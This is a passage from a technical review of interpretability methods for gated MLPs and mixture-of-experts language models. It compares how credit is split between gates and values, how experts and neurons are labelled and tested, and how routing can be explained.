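Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless froze the gate factors of SwiGLU models, along with attention patterns and normalisation. This turned the whole model into a linear map for a given input, which reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million. That accuracy does not justify attributing the whole activation to the value branch, because the equal split also reproduces the activation of 6 exactly. Golden's map is also valid only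 at the input it was computed for. Doubling either the value score or the gate factor raises the activation by 6. The frozen-gate map predicts this rise when the value score doubles but predicts no change when the gate factor doubles, while the equal split predicts a rise of 3 in both cases.

Empirical comparisons have not settled which convention is better for language models. Jafari and colleagues report that their method raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, but GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so this result does not test the equal split. The method also did better than ordinary attribution patching on Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gates, but there it also changed the treatment of attention, normalisation and activation functions.

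Each attention head also multiplies two terms, an attention weight and a value vector. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) treats the weight as the gate and the value as the signal, and gives all the credit to the signal by freezing the weight. Attribution graphs follow the same convention when they freeze attention patterns. Jafari and colleagues also freeze attention weights but give MLP gates half the credit, so their method credits selection by an MLP gate but not by an attention head. Comparisons of how much attention and MLP blocks contribute can therefore depend partly on the rules for dividing credit.

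Mixture-of-experts layers add another product by multiplying each selected expert's output by a routing weight. If an expert would add 2 to the answer score before weighting and its weight is 0.73, it adds 1.46, and an attribution method has to split the credit for that between the expert and the router. Freezing the choice of experts does not settle the split, because their weights can still vary. Treating a neuron's two branches, or an expert and its routing weight, as a single unit avoids the split, but then we cannot tell how much of the result came from the selection.

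## What unit should an explanation of a gated or expert model use?

An explanation of a prediction has to name parts of the model. In a mixture of experts, these units could be whole experts, the neurons inside them, or features that a second network learns from the model's activations. People should be able to interpret a useful unit, and changing it should have the effect its description predicts. In a model that selects its computations, the unit should also show why the model selected it and what it contributed.

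### Whole experts

Experts are a convenient unit because a layer has far fewer experts than neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that experts are also interpretable. The researchers first tested whether single neurons could identify concepts such as parts of speech or elements of LaTeX. For 58 concepts in 12 models, they trained linear probes on the $k$ most informative neurons of an MLP or an expert, with $k$ from 1 to 64. If a concept is spread across many neurons, a probe trained on only one of them does poorly.

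In the MoE models, one neuron was often almost enough, while dense models with a similar number of active parameters needed more. OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. The models that ran the smallest share of their experts had the clearest neurons.

The comparison favours MoE models in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best probe from any layer and, in MoE models, any expert, which gave MoE models many more chances to succeed. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent it, so the router had already done part of the sorting.

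To label each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages in which the expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream, along with the tokens the expert promoted there, and had the model describe the expert's role in one sentence. The model then used the description to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which it was not. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, which means the model found most of the active passages and raised few false alarms.

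The descriptions mostly concern narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another completes chemical names, and an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary into groups and measured how much the tokens each expert promoted differed from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with ten, which they take as further evidence of narrow tasks. However, splitting groups can never reduce this measure, so some increase was inevitable.

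To test the effect on predictions, they wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. One description implied that in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should run at the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. This criterion is weak because almost any expert that runs can meet it, since OLMoE runs only eight experts per token in each layer. On sentences written for other experts, the expert did not run in 80% of cases, which is below the 87.5% expected from random selection.

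These results show that the descriptions help predict when an expert runs. The contributions come from direct logit attribution, so the test does not show that removing the expert would make "room" less likely.

### One task or many unrelated ones?

*RouterInterp* reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that each expert handles a collection of unrelated fine-grained features. Text contains many more such features than a layer has experts, so experts have to handle more than one, and features that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert. Load balancing during training can also group unrelated features in one expert, because it spreads tokens on one subject over many experts.

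To test this, the researchers took the 20 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted the descriptions of these features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 would fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random features. Experts therefore cover several subjects, but fewer than expected by chance. For example, one expert responds both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

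The method assigns each feature to at most one expert. If several experts respond to the same family of features, this rule divides the family among them, which may make each expert look more mixed than it is.

The method explains routing using the 45 features most important to an expert's selection. Among passages where a feature is active, a language model compares those routed to the expert with those that aren't. It then combines the patterns it finds into one description. The researchers tested the descriptions on 15 passages routed to the expert and 85 that weren't. The table gives the average F1 scores.

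| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Passages where the expert writes most strongly (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| SAE features (RouterInterp) | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The paper's claim of about 65% higher detection accuracy than token statistics comes from the result for gpt-oss-20b. The explanations are still far from complete. With a slightly different SAE setting and almost the same F1 score, only 47% of the passages the scorer matched to an expert belonged to that expert, and the scorer found 64% of the passages it should have found.

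The 0.383 in this table and the scores above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues report come from tests of different difficulty. Always answering "active" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are active, but 0.26 when 15% are. Herbst and colleagues also tested on passages where an expert was most active, while RouterInterp used any passage in which the router selected the expert.

Both studies reject the idea that experts specialise in broad subjects, and much of their disagreement comes from their choice of passages. An expert might close LaTeX brackets when it writes most strongly and do a dozen unrelated things when it writes more weakly. A one-sentence label can describe the first activity correctly and miss the others. In the RouterInterp test, descriptions based on strong writes scored zero for 19% of OLMoE's experts. Labels are therefore useful summaries of an expert's most visible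 role, but a poor guide to everything the model would lose if that expert were deleted.

RouterInterp explains the features that lead the router to an expert. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) instead traces features back to the experts that write them. Before the SAE applies its threshold, the activation of a feature with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ is

$$w\cdot\sum_i g_i E_i(h)+b=\sum_i g_i\,w\cdot E_i(h)+b,$$

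so it splits exactly into one contribution per expert. If two experts contribute 3 and 1, the first accounts for 75% of their total. Most features get the bulk of their activation from a few experts, and different experts mostly dominate different features. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert dominates features for the programming language Java and another those for front-end web code.

### Neurons and learned features

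SAE features and transcoder features often have clear meanings, but they belong to a second network that only approximates the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether the model's own neurons could replace them. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the output matrix has mixed the neurons together. They used each neuron's activation before this mixing, which made the circuits they found in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

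They ranked the neurons by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average activation. The task was subject-verb agreement, and the measure was faithfulness,

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron averaged. If these three versions have logit differences of 5, 4.8 and 1, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Attention still worked normally in this test, so the 200 neurons are only the MLP part of the mechanism.

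Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the descriptions. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

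This is better causal evidence than the studies of whole experts provide. But 257 neurons are too many for a person to follow, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, and the 23 they interpreted are the most readable. Their method also freezes attention patterns and splits the credit for a gated neuron equally between its two branches, so a link between two neurons does not show whether the first opened the second's gate or supplied its value score.

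*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* makes gated neurons easier to interpret by treating each one as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. When the activation is strong, the positive feature responds mainly to the direction $w_{\mathrm{up}}+w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and the negative feature to $w_{\mathrm{up}}-w_{\mathrm{gate}}$. One neuron in Gemma 2B promotes "is" or "are" depending on the sign of its activation, so this method would give each word its own feature.

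Many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. In late layers, these features account for about half of all feature activations in typical transcoders, and often more. They are also the most stable across training runs. Two runs of a transcoder with about 32,000 features, started from different random points, had about 9,800 features in common, and 7,600 of these matched a neuron.

Learned features still capture some details that neurons miss. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the feature that best detected each phrase had its strongest activation on that phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Like experts, neurons are easiest to interpret when they are most active. At lower activations, the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

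### Neurons inside experts

If an expert handles several unrelated features, an explanation may need to name both the expert and the neurons inside it. The same study includes a preliminary test of this in MoE models, using attribution graphs built from neurons for 23 short prompts in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. In each layer, this model runs eight of 128 routed experts per token, plus a shared expert.

Only a few experts mattered in each layer. The Gini coefficient for influence across the routed experts averaged 0.92, close to complete concentration. Spreading each neuron's influence evenly over the eight experts active for that token gave 0.62. The most influential expert typically held more than half of the routed influence in its layer. So although the router selects eight experts, an explanation of a short prompt might need only one or two of them.

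The routed experts were often less important than the shared expert, which accounted for more than half of the total influence in most layers. No routed neurons remained in the graphs for layers 25 to 29. Routed experts may matter little in those layers, or the attribution method may miss their influence.

They also inspected a few graphs from two Qwen models by hand. In many layers, the neurons of one dominant expert had similar themes, but small groups of neurons within a single expert seemed to represent different features. This fits RouterInterp's account of mixed experts, although the graphs are too few to show how common the pattern is.

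### Making the route part of the explanation

An explanation can use the router's choice of experts to narrow the search for features, instead of searching all of them at once. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) gives every routed expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selects an expert, the method searches that expert's dictionary and uses up to four of its features to describe the expert's output. With eight experts running, it considers 4,096 of the 65,536 stored features and uses at most 32.

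They compared this with dictionaries tied to an expert's rank among the eight selected, and with dictionaries whose assignment to experts they reshuffled for every text. The table shows how much of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs each design explained on two tasks. In the first, the dictionary receives an expert's output and reconstructs it, and in the second, it predicts the output from the expert's input.

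| What selects the dictionary | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| The expert's rank, with 16 times as many features per dictionary | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| The expert's rank, with the same number of features per dictionary | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| The expert, with the assignment reshuffled for each text | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Knowing the expert was more useful than having 16 times as many features to choose from. Some of this advantage comes from the architecture. Each expert writes to a subspace of at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert ran narrows down where the output can lie. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much this contributes, or compared the dictionaries with the experts' own neurons. They tested one layer after a short training run, and did not check whether people can interpret the features or whether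 changing them affects the model's predictions. The method also records which expert ran but does not explain why.

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, address the reason for the choice by changing the architecture. Their model, SA-MoE, carries a second vector $s$ of 128 numbers for each token, which only the routers read. After each MoE layer, the model updates it by a learned amount $u_\ell$:

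$$s_{\ell+1}=\mathrm{clip}(s_\ell+u_\ell,\,-5,\,5).$$

The clip keeps every number between −5 and 5. The state starts at zero, so at layer $L$ it equals the sum of all the changes $\Delta s_\ell=s_{\ell+1}-s_\ell$ before that layer. Its contribution to the score gap between experts $a$ and $b$ therefore splits exactly by layer:

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot s_L=\sum_{\ell<L}(w_a-w_b)\cdot\Delta s_\ell,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the router's weights on the state. Suppose the state were a single number, three layers changed it by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, and the weight difference were 2. Their contributions would be 1.0, −0.4 and 0.8, and the state would favour expert $a$ by 1.4. Javat and Kazakov call this record a routing ledger.

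They converted two small dense models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M, into mixtures of experts with this state. The routers came to depend on it heavily. Removing its contribution from a router changed which two experts it selected in 87.6% of decisions in the SmolLM2-based model and 69.9% in the Gemma-based one. Compared with ordinary MoE models, computation rose by less than 1%, and perplexity changed by +0.19% and −0.06%, respectively. Average benchmark accuracy hardly changed in the SmolLM2-based model, but the Gemma result was too uncertain to rule out a drop of more than one percentage point.

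The ledger leaves out everything that reaches the router through the ordinary residual stream, and the numbers in the state have no assigned meaning. Like other splits of a router score, it also includes only direct contributions. In one training run of each model, the ledger's ranking of sources correlated with the effects of removing them at 0.37 in SmolLM2 and 0.82 in Gemma. Multiplying each change by its gradient raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.89. The ledger therefore reliably records one influence on routing, but it is less reliable for finding the sources whose removal matters most.

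### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to design MLP blocks from the start to have few enough active neurons to interpret. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoE-X, which has eight experts per layer and runs two of them. The experts use ReLU, which turns most of their neurons off completely. The router estimates how many neurons each expert would activate, based on the expert's input weights, and selects the experts with the fewest.

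They trained small models on records of chess games, where the board has known properties that neurons might represent. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron identifies each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

| MLP design | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
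|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| GeGLU | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Standard experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary experts provide most of the improvement in coverage. Most of the further gain in reconstruction comes from ReLU, which raised the score to 0.829 without the new router. GeGLU had the lowest loss but also the lowest readability scores. Its low readability could be partly because a gated neuron's positive and negative activations can mean different things.

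On ordinary text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for a standard MoE model and 22.8 for GPT-2 Small. The medium version had 14.8, compared with 15.4 and 17.2. MoE-X therefore performed about as well as a standard MoE model. Both did better than GPT-2, but they also use more parameters per token. In an automated test, descriptions of neurons in the small MoE-X were about as accurate as descriptions of SAE features in GPT-2, and those in the medium version were more accurate. Yang and colleagues did not test the effect of changing these neurons. Knowing that the router chose an expert because it had few active neurons also doesn't identify what in the text led to the choice.

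Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its activation function. A gating network picks eight neurons from a very large pool (in each of several parallel channels) and gives each a weight $g_i$. For one token, each channel then applies the matrix

$$W=\sum_{i\,\text{selected}} g_i\,w_{\mathrm{out},i}\,w_{\mathrm{in},i}^{\top}.$$

All the nonlinearity of the block is in the selection. In tests with models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design achieved better perplexity than conventional MLPs with the same training computation. Putting an activation function back into the neurons raised the perplexity of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Training times can still differ when computation is equal, because current hardware runs dense calculations more efficiently.

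The gating weights alone identify the matrix a token receives, so Schug could look up which other tokens receive a similar one. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, the nearest matches for "dog" included "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse", and a character's name matched other names. Some words, such as "wore", had no close or related matches.

The design also lets researchers change the selection without directly changing the content. For prompts such as "The turtle was", Schug replaced the gating weights with those from a prompt about a different noun and left the token's own vector in place. The prediction moved partway toward the adjective that fits the other noun, and it moved further when he replaced the weights at the noun than at "was". This is direct evidence, though from only one very small model, that selection carries some of the model's factual knowledge.

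### What a complete explanation of one prediction would report

Schug points out that holding the gating weights, attention patterns and normalisation statistics constant turns his whole model into a single affine map, up to the final softmax, much as freezing the gates did in Golden's work on SwiGLU models. An explanation can then split the prediction exactly into contributions from the input and the model's fixed terms, but a complete explanation also has to account for how the model computed the values that were held constant.

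For the prompt "Paris is in", suppose again that the model prefers "France" to "Spain" by 4 logits. With invented numbers, a complete explanation might look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Content moved by heads | A head gives "Paris" an attention weight of 0.88 and copies information about the city to "in" |
| Experts and neurons selected | Expert 7 runs and contributes 2.5 of the 4 logits, mostly through one neuron with an open gate |
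| What selected them | Expert 7's score is 0.3 above the cutoff, and the head contributed 0.5 to that lead. The head's output also opened the neuron's gate. An earlier MLP raised the head's attention to "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.88 |
| Choices held fixed | Removing the head's output lowers the preference for "France" by 1 logit with the experts fixed and by 3 when the routers can choose again |

The right unit depends on what is being explained. Attention heads are the right unit for explaining how information moves between tokens, while experts and neurons are better for explaining the computation that the gate or router selects. The reasons an expert is selected lie in the part of the residual stream that controls routing.

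An explanation of this kind also needs a stopping point, because every choice depends on earlier ones. The routing margin could serve as a practical limit. The head's contribution of 0.5 exceeds expert 7's margin of 0.3, so the explanation should include the head. It could leave out a component that contributed 0.1, unless several such components together exceeded the margin.
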